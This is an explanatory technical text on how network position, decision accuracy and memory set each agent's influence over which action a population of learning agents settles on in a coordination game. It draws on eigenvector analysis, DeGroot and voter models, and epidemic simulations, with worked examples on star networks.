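Here u_r and v_r are the left and right eigenvectors for κ_r, and u_r · q(0) is the sum of the starting leans weighted by u_r. The pattern for the leading eigenvalue outgrows all the others. Every entry of its right eigenvector v is positive, so if its weighted sum is positive, all the leans are positive after some time T.

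T does not depend on how strong the initial leans are, because halving them all halves the linear solution at every later time and leaves its signs unchanged. With symmetric payoffs, the first term that the linear approximation ignores is cubic, so halving the leans divides the error by about eight. If the agents start close enough to indifference, the error at time T is therefore too small to reverse the sign of any lean, and all leans are positive at that time in the actual dynamics too.

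The second phase no longer needs the approximation. Guo argues only that the population then goes to agreement on D because the indifference point is unstable. That is not quite enough, since some patterns of disagreement return to an unstable indifference point. The missing step follows from the order-preserving property of cooperative systems. We can compare the network with a copy whose leans start at a tiny multiple of v, small enough that every agent's lean in the copy is below its actual lean. All leans in the copy rise at first, at the rate κ, and in a cooperative system leans that are all rising keep rising. The actual leans stay above those in the copy, so none can fall back to zero. The argument for C is the same with the signs reversed.

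Guo suggests that agents might start this close to indifference when they do not understand the game well, or know little about the payoffs or what others will do. The proposition does not specify how large ε is for a given network, and the prediction becomes less accurate as the agents' initial preferences get stronger.

### The star from start to finish

The other two eigenvalues of the star's Jacobian are −0.76 and −1.74, so their patterns fade. The slower-fading one has the proportions 1, 3.14 and −1.47 for the centre, agent 1 and agent 2, so agent 1 leans most strongly and agent 2 leans the opposite way from the other two. The starting leans contain a good deal of this pattern, which hides the growing one at first. The table gives the linear solution up to time 4 and the resting point of the full equation.

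| Time | Centre | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 2 | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Long run | −3.34 | −1.63 | −3.54 |

Agent 2 pulls the centre below zero at about t = 0.62, and the centre then pulls agent 1 below zero at about t = 1.81. Agent 2's memory and its neighbour both weaken its lean at first, but the lean never changes sign. By the time all three agents favour C, the largest lean is only about 0.11, so the linear approximation is still very accurate, as the proof requires.

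In the long run, all three agents favour C. The centre plays it about 84% of the time, agent 1 about 69% and agent 2 about 97%.

Guo also compared the full dynamics with the growing pattern alone. The two match poorly before about t = 2, while the fading patterns are still present, and best at intermediate times, before the leans in the full dynamics level off.

### What the other eigenvalues show

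The second-largest eigenvalue of J helps show whether the network could settle into a split between C and D. Fontan and Altafini studied a model of group decisions in which influence levels off in the same way, and proved that equilibria with opinions of both signs can exist only if the strength of social influence exceeds a second threshold. That threshold depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the network's weight matrix.

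Their argument also applies to Guo's equation if h + l is not negative or if all agents are belief-based learners. In either case, a split is impossible unless J has at least two positive eigenvalues. For the star, J has only one, so the agents end up agreeing from almost any start, however strong their initial preferences are.

Two triangles joined by a single link, the network used earlier to illustrate a split, behave differently. Suppose the agents are identical belief-based learners with ψ = 1 and h − l = 2. The two largest eigenvalues of G are 2.41 and 1.73, so the corresponding eigenvalues of J become positive when λ passes 0.41 and 0.58. When λ is between these values, small leans grow and the whole network must agree. Above 0.58, the triangles may be able to settle on different actions. Proposition 5 still holds there because agents who start close enough to indifference reach agreement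 before a split can develop, though agents with strong opposing leans may not.

### How the two eigenvectors are related

A simple formula links the influence vector to the response vector:

u_i is proportional to v_i λ_i / (1 + η_i)

To see why, let w_i stand for λ_i / (1 + η_i). Multiplying J_ij by w_i cancels the factor 1 + η_i and leaves G_ij (h − l)λ_i λ_j / 4. Swapping i and j does not change this expression, because G is symmetric. Therefore

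w_i J_ij = w_j J_ji

Now multiply the equation for the response vector, κv_i = sum over j of J_ij v_j, by w_i. Replacing w_i J_ij with w_j J_ji gives

κ(w_i v_i) = sum over j of (w_j v_j) J_ji

This is the equation for the influence vector, with w_i v_i in place of u_i. The leading left eigenvector is unique up to scaling, so u_i must be proportional to w_i v_i.

In the star, all agents have the same η, so the weights are proportional to v_i λ_i. These products are 0.61, 0.27 and 1.00, and dividing each by their total again gives 0.32, 0.15 and 0.53. The centre moves further than agent 2 as the pattern grows, but agent 2 has more influence because its λ is twice as large.

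Using v in place of u can reverse the prediction. Suppose agent 2 starts at −0.15 instead of −0.18. Weighting the leans by v gives 0.121 + 0.055 − 0.150, which is positive and predicts D. Weighting them by u gives 0.032 + 0.015 − 0.080, which is negative and correctly predicts C.

The identity also gives the weights for initial preferences measured from behaviour. Near indifference, an agent with lean q plays D with a frequency of about ½ + λq/4, so its lean is about 4/λ times the difference between that frequency and ½. Substituting this into the weighted sum cancels λ_i and leaves a weight on each agent's initial frequency proportional to v_i / (1 + η_i). For the star, these weights are 0.44, 0.20 and 0.36. The centre therefore has the most influence per percentage point of frequency, although agent 2 has the most per unit of lean. Both sets of weights predict the same winner if the original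 weights are applied to leans and the new ones to frequencies.

Multiplying each row i of J by w_i makes the matrix symmetric, so J has only real eigenvalues. Near indifference, leans therefore never spiral or oscillate, though an individual lean can still change sign, as two do in the star.

The two eigenvectors play similar roles in research on opinion dynamics. Bizyaeva and colleagues found that the right eigenvector determines the pattern of opinions that emerges, while the left eigenvector determines how much a small constant input to each agent affects which of the two outcomes emerges. They call the left eigenvector's entries agreement centrality. Near the threshold, the left eigenvector therefore weights both constant inputs and initial leans.

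*Fast-and-flexible decision-making with modulatory interactions* (2024) extends this type of model with interactions in which one agent's opinion changes how strongly others affect each other. These interactions don't change the Jacobian at the neutral point, because they involve products of opinions, which are negligible next to the opinions themselves when those are small. The threshold and both eigenvectors therefore stay the same. Similarly, a designer of learning agents can expect a new feature to alter the influence weights only if it changes how leans respond to one another at indifference.

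### Computing the weights for a large network

Solving the equations by hand is practical only for very small networks. For larger ones, a simple method called power iteration starts with equal weights and updates them repeatedly. Each update uses the transpose of J (J with its rows and columns exchanged) plus the shift s.

1. Calculate the entries of J.
2. Choose s so that J_ii + s is positive for every agent.
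3. Give each of the n agents a weight of 1/n.
4. Replace each weight u_i by (J_ii + s)u_i plus the sum of J_ji u_j over agent i's neighbours j, using the old weights throughout.
5. Add up the new weights and divide each by the total.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the weights stop changing.

The total in step 5 approaches κ + s, so subtracting s from it gives the growth rate κ. If the total settles below s, κ is negative and small leans fade.

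For the star, s = 1 is enough. The diagonal entries become 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.625, and the weights develop as follows.

| Round | Centre | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total minus s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.172 | 0.483 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.157 | 0.528 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.144 | 0.528 | 0.296 |
| 6 | 0.322 | 0.146 | 0.532 | 0.308 |

Without the shift, power iteration would find the wrong eigenvector, because it converges to the one whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. For the star, that eigenvalue is −1.74, and its eigenvector describes a fading pattern of disagreement. Adding 1 changes the three eigenvalues to 1.31, 0.24 and −0.74, so the one we want becomes the largest in absolute value. A shift much larger than necessary slows convergence because it makes the eigenvalues relatively more similar. In the long run, the error shrinks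 by about 44% per round with s = 1 but by only about 10% with s = 10.

Each round also corresponds to a short step of time in the game, of length 1/s. Before rescaling, an agent's entry after k rounds is proportional to the total effect that a small lean at that agent has on everyone's leans k steps later. The first round counts its effect on itself and its neighbours, the second adds the effect on its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Klemm and colleagues similarly describe the method as counting the walks through the network that begin at each node. In their simulated epidemics near the threshold for large outbreaks, counts of walks two or three steps long predicted how far an infection would spread from each node about as well as the eigenvector did. Two rounds are also enough in the star to bring every weight to within about 0.01 of its final value.

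Each round uses every link once in each direction, so the method remains practical for networks with millions of links. For a few thousand agents or fewer, a standard eigenvalue routine is usually more convenient. Most routines return right eigenvectors, so the user should supply the transpose of J. The user should also select the largest eigenvalue, not the one with the largest absolute value. The routine may return the vector with all its signs reversed, which multiplying by −1 corrects. Running the routine on J itself gives v, and the products v_i λ_i / (1 + η_i), scaled to add up to one, should reproduce the weights. If they do not, the most likely mistake is that λ_i and λ_j, or η_i and η_j, were swapped in the formula for J_ij.

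## How network position sets influence

If all agents forget at the same rate, respond equally strongly to their preferences and give forgone payoffs the same weight, only their positions in the network can make one agent's initial preference count for more than another's. How much position matters depends on how agents combine what reaches them from their neighbours. On a star with nine leaves, the centre can hold a tenth, a quarter or half of the total influence, depending on the rule they use.

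### When agents add up their payoffs

In Guo's model, an agent adds up the payoffs from all its neighbours. With identical agents, the Jacobian is then symmetric. Leaving out the constants that all agents share gives one equation per agent:

μu_i = c d_i u_i + sum over neighbours j of u_j, where c = (1 − η)(h + l) / [(1 + η)(h − l)]

Here d_i is the agent's degree, μ is the leading eigenvalue of this simplified system, and c is the strength of habit relative to the neighbours' pull.

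For belief-based learners, c is zero and the weights are the eigenvector centralities. On the nine-leaf star, μ times a leaf's weight equals the centre's weight, and μ times the centre's weight equals nine leaf weights. This gives μ = 3, so the centre has three times the weight of a leaf and a quarter of the total. If all nine leaves start with the same lean towards C, the centre can lead the group to D only if its lean towards D is more than three times as strong as each leaf's lean towards C.

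When η is below 1 and h + l is positive, habit gives hubs a further advantage. Near indifference, an agent's payoff from each neighbour is about (h + l)/2, whichever action the agent plays. An agent with many neighbours therefore gets a higher total payoff, which reinforces its slight initial preference faster. On the nine-leaf star, the centre's weight relative to a leaf becomes 4c + √(16c² + 9). With h = 2 and l = −1, the centre's share rises from 25% for belief-based learners to 28% when η is 0.5 and 34% for reinforcement learners. With h = 1 and l = −2, h + l is negative, and the centre's share for reinforcement learners falls to 18%.

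Adding a constant to every payoff therefore changes influence too. Adding 10 to both payoffs, h = 2 and l = −1, raises the centre's share of influence among reinforcement learners from 34% to 86%.

Network position still matters when agents also differ in behaviour. Guo simulated 100,000 networks of 100 agents each, with randomly drawn parameters and initial leans. The population chose D more often when agents' initial leans towards D correlated more closely with their eigenvector centrality. Correlation between these leans and decision accuracy had a similar but smaller effect.

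### When agents average their payoffs

Averaging is more natural than adding if every agent has the same number of encounters per day, however many neighbours it has. Dividing each agent's payoffs by its degree changes the Jacobian to

J_ii = −ψ + (1 − η)(h + l)λ/4

J_ij = G_ij (1 + η)(h − l)λ / (4d_i), for two different agents i and j

The diagonal entries are now equal, so they do not affect the eigenvectors. To find the influence vector, try giving each agent a weight equal to its degree. Apart from a constant, the sum down column i is then

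sum over j of d_j × G_ji / d_j = sum over j of G_ji = d_i

The degrees therefore form a left eigenvector. Its entries are all positive, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem it belongs to the leading eigenvalue. Influence is proportional to degree for any η that the agents share, and habit no longer gives hubs extra influence.

The response vector has equal entries, so the growing pattern moves all agents equally far. The growth rate, −ψ + λ(h − ηl)/2, does not depend on the network. With averaged payoffs, the network therefore affects whose initial preferences count, but not whether small preferences grow.

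With averaged payoffs on the nine-leaf star, the centre has a weight of 9 and each leaf has a weight of 1, so the centre has half the total weight. Suppose the centre starts at 0.02 and every leaf at −0.01. The weighted sum is then 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, which predicts D. With summed payoffs and belief-based learning, the centre's weight is 3 instead of 9, so the sum is 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03, which predicts C. Averaging divides each leaf's effect on the centre by nine but leaves the centre's effect on each leaf unchanged.

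The gap widens as the star grows. With n leaves, the centre's share of influence stays at 1/2 under averaging, but is 1/(1 + √n) for belief-based learners who add up payoffs, or 1/11 with 100 leaves.

### Averaging opinions

The DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, gives the same weights as averaged payoffs. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied this model when each person starts with an independent, noisy estimate of the truth. They found that a large society's opinions converge to the truth exactly when the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the society grows. If everyone weights their neighbours equally, a person's influence on the final opinion is their degree divided by the sum of all degrees. The centre of a star therefore has half the total influence however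 many leaves there are, so its initial error never averages out.

Since the DeGroot model is linear, these weights apply to any starting opinions, not only to those near indifference.

Network position determines influence over the final opinion only if opinions settle. In Golub and Jackson's example of a three-person star, nobody puts any weight on their own opinion. At each step, the leaves adopt the centre's opinion and the centre adopts the leaves' average, so the two sides can swap opinions forever. If everyone keeps the same positive weight on their own opinion, the swapping dies out and influence is still proportional to degree.

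DeGroot averaging can also describe play in a coordination game. *How central agents affect group behaviour and the speed of learning* (Opolot, 2018) analyses a game in which each agent chooses a number and loses the squared distance between that number and each neighbour's previous choice, weighted by how much that neighbour matters. The agent's best reply is the weighted average of its neighbours' previous choices.

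People may also pay more or less attention to popular neighbours. In *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2023) make the weight on neighbour j proportional to d_j^α, where d_j is the number of neighbours j has. A positive α gives popular neighbours more weight, and a negative α gives them less. Agent i's influence is then proportional to d_i^α times the sum of d_j^α over its neighbours. On a star, α makes no difference, because each leaf has only one neighbour and all the centre's neighbours have the same degree.

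Links among the leaves change the hub's share. Cheng and colleagues consider a society in which a hub is linked to everyone and the others have one further link each on average. As the society grows, the hub's share approaches 1/3 when α is 0 and zero when α is −1.

In *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018), agents add up evidence instead of averaging opinions, and those with higher eigenvector centrality again have more influence on the final belief. Each agent treats what it hears from neighbours as new, independent evidence, which Bayes' rule adds up on a logarithmic scale, much as Guo's agents add up payoffs.

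### Copying a neighbour

In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions and occasionally copies a neighbour's. Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*, compared two ways of choosing who copies whom. In the first, a random agent copies a random neighbour. In the second, the agent at one end of a random link copies the agent at the other, with both directions equally likely.

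If neighbours i and j disagree in a population of N agents, then under the first rule i copies j in the next step with probability 1/(N d_i), and j copies i with probability 1/(N d_j). An agent with many neighbours is less likely to copy any particular one. If we weight each agent's opinion by its degree, the expected changes from these two events are equal and opposite, so the expected degree-weighted share of D supporters stays constant. Once everyone agrees, that share is 1 if they agree on D and 0 otherwise, so the probability of agreement on D equals the initial degree-weighted share. If only the centre of the nine-leaf star starts with D, D wins half the time, because the centre has half the total degree.

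Under the second rule, i is as likely to copy j as j is to copy i, so the unweighted share stays constant on average. All agents have equal influence, and D wins only a tenth of the time if it starts at the centre.

Suchecki and colleagues confirmed the difference on simulated networks of 1,000 agents. The better-connected half started with one opinion and the other half with the opposite one. The average opinion quickly shifted towards that of the better-connected half when randomly chosen agents copied a neighbour, but did not move when links were chosen at random instead.

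In another variant, the invasion process, a random agent imposes its opinion on a random neighbour, which reverses the ranking. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) shows that each agent's weight is then inversely proportional to its degree. On the nine-leaf star, every leaf that acts overwrites the centre, and the centre's share is only 1/82. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) reports that on a star of N agents, a new opinion's chance of taking over falls roughly as 1/N² if it starts at the centre and as 1/N if it starts at a leaf.

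| Rule on the nine-leaf star | Centre's weight relative to a leaf | Centre's share |
|---|---|---|
| Summed payoffs, belief-based learning | 3 | 1/4 |
| Averaged payoffs | 9 | 1/2 |
| DeGroot averaging with equal weights | 9 | 1/2 |
| Voter model, random agent copies a neighbour | 9 | 1/2 |
| Voter model, random link | 1 | 1/10 |
| Invasion process | 1/9 | 1/82 |

When interactions occur over randomly chosen links, a hub has more chances to spread its opinion but also loses it faster, and the two effects cancel. With summed payoffs and belief-based learning, a hub also affects more agents, but its initial preference fades no faster than that of an agent with one link, so the hub has more influence.

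### Dynamical influence as the general principle

*Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) catalogues more than 300 measures of a node's importance in a network. Researchers can use the dynamical influence of Klemm and colleagues to choose among them, because it is a left eigenvector of the matrix that describes the process being studied. Degree, eigenvector centrality and equal weights are each correct for particular processes.

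Klemm and colleagues tested the idea by simulating epidemics on a well-known social network, a karate club with 34 members and 77 links. An infected member passed the disease to each neighbour with a fixed probability and then became immune. They ran a million outbreaks starting from each member and recorded the average share of the club infected. While infections are rare, the risks from several infected neighbours add up, so dynamical influence is the same as eigenvector centrality in this model.

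At an infection probability of 0.15, the critical value at which large outbreaks become possible, the ranking by dynamical influence had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by outbreak size. The correlation was 0.86 for degree and 0.79 for betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that pass through a node.

Far from the critical value, degree was the better predictor. When infection is unlikely, an outbreak rarely gets beyond the first person's neighbours, so the rest of the network hardly matters. When infection is very likely, almost every outbreak spreads through the whole network, and the starting point mainly affects whether the disease survives its first few steps. Dynamical influence was still the best predictor over a broad middle range, including outbreaks that infected up to about 10% of the network on average.

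An epidemic has to start with at least one whole infected person, so it may die out or level off before the leading pattern emerges. Leans in Guo's model can start small enough to avoid this, even when growth is fast.

### An agent beside several hubs

If links form at random among agents with given degrees, eigenvector centrality is on average proportional to degree. In a particular network, however, an agent can have higher centrality than neighbours with more links.

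Suppose a middle agent is linked to three hubs, and each hub is also linked to three leaves. With summed payoffs and belief-based learning, the weights are 3 for the middle agent, √6 (about 2.45) for each hub, and 1 for each leaf. The middle agent has the largest weight, although it has three neighbours and each hub has four, because all its neighbours are hubs, with a total weight of about 7.35. A hub's neighbours are the middle agent and three leaves, with a total weight of 6.

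More generally, if the middle agent is linked to k hubs with r leaves each, it outranks them when k(k − 1) is greater than r. An agent with five neighbours can therefore outrank five hubs with 20 neighbours each. Klemm and colleagues found the same effect in epidemics on a small network, where the best spreader was a node linked to the nodes of highest degree.

Averaging payoffs reverses the order. In the example with three hubs, each hub has a weight of 4 and the middle agent a weight of 3. Identifying the most influential agent therefore requires knowing whether agents add or average their payoffs.

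High scores that come from influential neighbours can mislead someone choosing several leaders at once. In *Network Communities of Dynamical Influence*, Clark, Punzo and Macdonald (2019) looked for the nodes that could lead a network to agreement fastest if they received a constant push. Some nodes scored high only because they were linked to more influential ones, and were not effective leaders themselves. This is not a problem for small initial leans, because the weighted sum adds up the agents' contributions.

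### When a few agents hold nearly all the influence

With summed payoffs, the eigenvector can concentrate on one hub and its neighbours, which network scientists call localisation. For example, in a ring of 1,000 agents with nine leaves attached to one of them, that agent has 11 neighbours and the other ring agents have two each.

With belief-based learning, the hub and its 11 neighbours hold about 93% of the influence, although they make up 1.2% of the population. The leading eigenvalue of G is about 3.35, and an agent's weight falls by about two-thirds with each step along the ring away from the hub. With averaged payoffs, the same 12 agents hold 1.2% of the influence, exactly their share of the population.

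If only a few links join a star to a group in which everyone has d neighbours, most of the influence lies in whichever has the larger leading eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is √n for a star with n leaves and d for the group. A star with 100 leaves has an eigenvalue of 10, so it has more influence than a group of any size whose members have nine neighbours each, but less than one whose members have eleven.

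Localisation also makes the prediction harder to rely on. Since the agents are identical and add up their payoffs, the response vector equals the influence vector, so agents far from the hub barely respond at first. If leans could grow on the ring without the hub, distant stretches may develop strong leans of their own before the hub's influence reaches them. The weighted sum then predicts the outcome only if everyone starts extremely close to indifference. If leans could not grow on the ring without the hub, distant agents stay almost indifferent even in the long run.

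A missing or mistaken link can also change the weights. *Dynamical importance and network perturbations* (Young and Porter, 2024) discusses a limit on how far adding or removing one link can turn the leading eigenvector of an undirected network. The sine of the angle is at most 1 divided by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of G. With a gap of 10, the eigenvector turns by less than six degrees. With a gap below 1, which can occur in ring-like networks and weakly linked communities, the limit is above 1 and doesn't restrict the angle, because a sine is never more than 1.

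### When attention runs one way

In a directed network, an agent can watch and respond to another agent that does not watch it. With summed payoffs and belief-based learning, an agent's entry in the influence vector is proportional to the total influence of the agents who watch it, and its entry in the response vector is proportional to the total response of the agents it watches. The two vectors can therefore differ even when all agents learn in the same way.

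Degree also stops being the right measure of influence when agents average. In an example from Golub and Jackson, agent 1 splits its attention equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 watches only agent 1, and agent 3 watches only agent 2. Their influences are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Agents 1 and 3 each have one watcher, but agent 1 has twice the influence because it gets all of its watcher's attention, while agent 3 gets only half. Agent 2 has two watchers but the same influence as agent 1.

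When agents copy along randomly chosen links, the degree ratio is a rough substitute for the eigenvector. A node's degree ratio is the number of agents it affects divided by the number that affect it. This substitute is correct on average over random networks with the same degrees. In an undirected network the ratio is always 1, which matches the equal weights found above.

Klemm and colleagues tested this substitute on a directed network of 47 regions of the macaque cortex. They placed a simulated oscillator at each region, started them all in phase, and connected an extra oscillator with a different, fixed phase to one region. They measured how quickly the network synchronized with the extra oscillator. Across regions, this speed had a rank correlation of 0.97 with dynamical influence and 0.66 with the degree ratio. With chaotic oscillators, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.65. The extra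 oscillator acted throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of a sustained input rather than an initial state.

How much an agent listens to others can matter more than how many listen to it. Opolot describes a group of n agents in which everyone watches a leader. The leader puts a weight of 1 − ε on its own previous action and divides ε equally among the others, each of whom gives equal weight to everyone but itself. The leader's influence is 1/(1 + (n − 1)ε). With nine followers, this is 10% when ε is 1, about 53% when ε is 0.1, and 100% when ε is 0 and the leader listens to nobody else.

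The last result does not carry over to Guo's learning rule. A DeGroot leader who listens to nobody keeps its opinion forever, but a learning agent that watches nobody earns nothing from matching, so its lean fades at the rate ψ. If the nine followers are belief-based learners who watch the leader and one another, the leader's weight is only 9/8 of a follower's, or 1/9 of the total influence.

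## How accuracy, memory and attention change influence

On a fixed network, an agent's influence depends on how it learns. An agent has more influence if it acts more sharply on its preferences (higher accuracy) or forgets more slowly, but learning from the payoffs of actions it didn't take tends to make it more of a follower. The effect of accuracy depends on how influence is measured, because a more accurate agent can have more influence per unit of preference but less per unit of visible behaviour.

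### Why accuracy and memory raise influence

Guo's Claim 2 states that agent i's influence u_i

- falls as its forgetting rate ψ_i rises
- rises with its decision accuracy λ_i, if h + l is positive or η_i is 1

Guo infers both results from the equation for u_i. But changing an agent's parameters also changes κ and the other agents' weights, so the equation alone does not prove either result.

*On the effect of the perturbation of a nonnegative matrix* (Elsner, Johnson and Neumann, 1982) proves the theorem needed for the missing step. If a matrix has no negative entries and every row connects to every other, raising some entries of row i makes entry i of the leading right eigenvector grow by a larger factor than any other entry. The influence vector is the leading right eigenvector of the transpose of J. Both ψ_i and λ_i appear only in column i of J, which is row i of the transpose. The diagonal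 shift used earlier removes any negative entries, so the theorem applies.

The proof is short, and we can write it directly in terms of influence.

1. Lower agent i's forgetting rate or raise its accuracy. Under Guo's conditions, some entries in column i of J rise and none fall, so the leading eigenvalue κ rises.
2. Take any other agent m and divide its equation by u_m. This gives κ = J_mm + [sum over neighbours j of J_jm u_j / u_m]. Column m of J has not changed.
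3. Suppose m's weight grew by the largest factor in the network, or tied for the largest. Then no ratio u_j / u_m has risen, so the right side has not risen either.
4. The left side has risen, which is a contradiction. Agent i's weight must therefore have grown by the largest factor.

If the weights add up to one, the largest factor must be above 1, so agent i's share rises.

Guo's condition on h + l turns out to be unnecessary whenever initial leans matter. The proof needs only a rise in κ, and κ responds to accuracy at the rate

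dκ/dλ_i = (κ + ψ_i) u_i v_i / (λ_i × [sum over j of u_j v_j])

This follows from the standard formula for how an eigenvalue responds to a small change in its matrix. The factor κ + ψ_i appears because every entry in column i, apart from −ψ_i, is proportional to λ_i. If κ is positive, the expression is positive, whatever the sign of h + l.

The sign of h + l affects how much influence an agent gains from accuracy. For example, suppose two linked reinforcement learners have equal forgetting rates, but one is four times as accurate as the other. With h = 2 and l = −1, habit strengthens existing preferences, and the more accurate agent has 2.56 times the influence of the other. With h = 1 and l = −2, habit works against existing preferences, and the ratio falls to 1.56.

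### How large the effects are

For two linked belief-based learners, the influence equations are

- (κ + ψ₁)u₁ = ½(h − l)λ₁u₂
- (κ + ψ₂)u₂ = ½(h − l)λ₂u₁

Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives

u₁/u₂ = √[λ₁(κ + ψ₂) / (λ₂(κ + ψ₁))]

With equal forgetting rates, this simplifies to √(λ₁/λ₂). The two agents in the example that introduced left eigenvectors had accuracies of 1 and 4, and the more accurate one had twice the weight rather than four times, because its partner's lean also matters. The partner can move the accurate agent, whose behaviour then moves the partner in return.

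Memory affects influence less when leans grow faster. When h − l is 2, both agents have an accuracy of 1, and their forgetting rates are 0.5 and 1, the agent with the longer memory has 1.28 times the influence of the other. If both accuracies are 4, the ratio is only 1.06, because the leans grow so fast that neither agent has time to forget much. With equal accuracies and a positive κ, the influence ratio is always below the square root of the ratio of forgetting rates, which is √2 here.

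For this pair, κ is positive exactly when λ₁λ₂(h − l)²/4 is greater than ψ₁ψ₂. Only the product of the accuracies matters, so a very accurate agent can make up for an inaccurate partner. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) reports a related threshold for two reinforcement learners with separate exploration rates, which act like the inverse of λ. In some games, the learners can have three resting points below the critical exploration rates but only one above them.

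In Guo's three-agent star, agent 2 has twice the accuracy of the others and half their forgetting rate, so the example combines the effects of accuracy and memory. Changing one parameter at a time separates the two effects.

| How agent 2 differs from the others | κ | Centre | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Twice the accuracy | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
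| Half the forgetting rate | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Either change alone makes κ positive and puts agent 2 ahead of the centre. The two changes have almost the same effect on the weights here, but near indifference a long memory preserves the agent's own lean, while accuracy mainly makes that lean more visible to its neighbours. Guo describes accurate agents with long memories as stubborn, and in this case the word fits memory better than accuracy.

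Accuracy can also outweigh position. In a star of belief-based learners with n leaves and equal forgetting rates, a leaf that is L times as accurate as everyone else has L/√(n − 1 + L) times the centre's weight. It overtakes the centre once L passes 1.62 with two leaves, or 3.37 with nine.

### When other agents gain too

The theorem compares growth factors, so other agents' shares can rise too. Elsner and colleagues point out that the entry with the largest relative change need not have the largest absolute change.

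For example, suppose two nine-leaf stars are linked at their centres and all agents are identical belief-based learners. Each centre has 14.1% of the influence and each leaf has 4.0%. If one leaf becomes four times as accurate, its share rises to 16.3%. The share of the centre next to it rises to 15.6%, while the other centre's falls to 10.6%. The accurate leaf makes leans grow faster in its star, which shifts influence towards that star.

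Improving accuracy is a more reliable way to gain influence than forming a new link. Higher accuracy makes other agents respond more strongly to agent i without directly making i more responsive to them, whereas a link strengthens responses in both directions. In *Semi-Monotonicity for Spectral Centrality Measures*, Boldi, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difference in social networks, where a new follower always helps but a new friend may reduce a person's importance. They prove that when two agents in a connected undirected network form a link, at least one of them gains eigenvector centrality as a share of the total, though the other may lose some.

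Suppose one leaf of a nine-leaf star is also linked to an outlying agent. With summed payoffs and identical belief-based learners, linking the centre to the outlying agent raises that agent's share of influence from 3.0% to 10.1%. The centre's share falls from 24.1% to 23.3%, even though it gains a neighbour.

### Leans and visible behaviour

The weights above apply to leans. If we instead measure initial preferences by the probability of playing D, each agent's weight is proportional to u_i/λ_i.

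For two belief-based learners with equal forgetting rates, the ratio of these new weights is √(λ₂/λ₁), the inverse of the ratio for leans. If the accuracies are λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1, the more accurate agent has twice the other's weight per unit of lean but half its weight per percentage point of behaviour.

The two calculations below use the earlier example, in which agent 1 had an accuracy of 1 and a lean of 0.03, and agent 2 had an accuracy of 4 and a lean of −0.02.

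| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial lean | 0.03 | −0.02 | |
| Weight per unit of lean | 1 | 2 | −0.01 |
| Initial probability of D, minus one half | 0.0075 | −0.02 | |
| Weight per unit of probability | 1 | 0.5 | −0.0025 |

Both sums are negative, so both predict C. Agent 2 has a smaller lean but a larger visible preference, and its smaller weight in the last row does not cancel that out. If an agent becomes more accurate while its lean stays the same, its visible preference grows more than its weight per percentage point shrinks.

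In the three-agent star, this change of unit gives the centre more influence than agent 2. If agent 2 differed from the others only in accuracy, its share per percentage point would be 0.27, slightly less than the 0.29 it would have with no difference. If it differed only in memory, its share would be 0.42 in either unit. A longer memory therefore raises influence whichever way we measure initial preferences.

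In larger networks, higher accuracy does not always reduce an agent's share per percentage point. In the two linked stars, the leaf that became four times as accurate gained slightly on this measure too, from 4.0% to 4.6%, because influence shifted towards its star. A second, weaker guarantee from Elsner and colleagues is that when several rows of a matrix rise, the largest growth factor belongs to one of those rows. For the response vector, this means that when a belief-based learner becomes more accurate, at least one neighbour's share per percentage point grows by a larger factor than the learner's own.

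### Which unit suits which data

The choice of unit depends on what the researcher sets or observes.

- **Attractions set in code.** A programmer who gives software agents their initial attractions knows their leans and should weight them by u_i.
- **An invented payoff history.** An experimenter can give an agent a record of past payoffs. The learning rule turns the record into a lean, so u_i is again the right weight.
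- **Observed opening choices.** Frequencies of play by people or language models need the weights u_i/λ_i. Small preferences are hard to measure in this way, since even 2,500 independent choices leave a standard error of one percentage point.
- **Probabilities read from a language model.** If the model follows the logit rule, the logarithm of the odds of D against C equals λ_i q_i exactly. These log-odds also need the weights u_i/λ_i, and they remain accurate when the probability is far from one half.

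Choice data alone cannot show how large a lean is, because only the product λ_i q_i affects behaviour. *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* (Schaaf, Miletić and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar ambiguity in studies of human reinforcement learning. People may differ in how sharply they act on values or in how much they value the outcomes, and comparing models of their choices cannot separate the two.

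This ambiguity can change the apparent ranking of agents. Suppose agent 2 in the pair above has an accuracy of 1 but values every point four times as much as agent 1 does. Its choices and its weight per percentage point would stay the same. However, its initial lean would be −0.08 instead of −0.02, and its weight per unit of lean would be half of agent 1's instead of double. Weights based on behaviour are therefore safer when researchers know agents only through their choices. Weights per unit of lean can be compared across agents only if all the leans are on a common scale, such as points in the game.

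The payoff scale also affects estimates of accuracy. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) note that multiplying every payoff by some number divides the fitted λ by the same number. A language model's sampling temperature affects λ too, because halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of the model's choices, just as doubling λ would. Researchers therefore cannot separate the two effects using choices recorded at one temperature, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun suggest that an experiment using the model's token scores could separate them.

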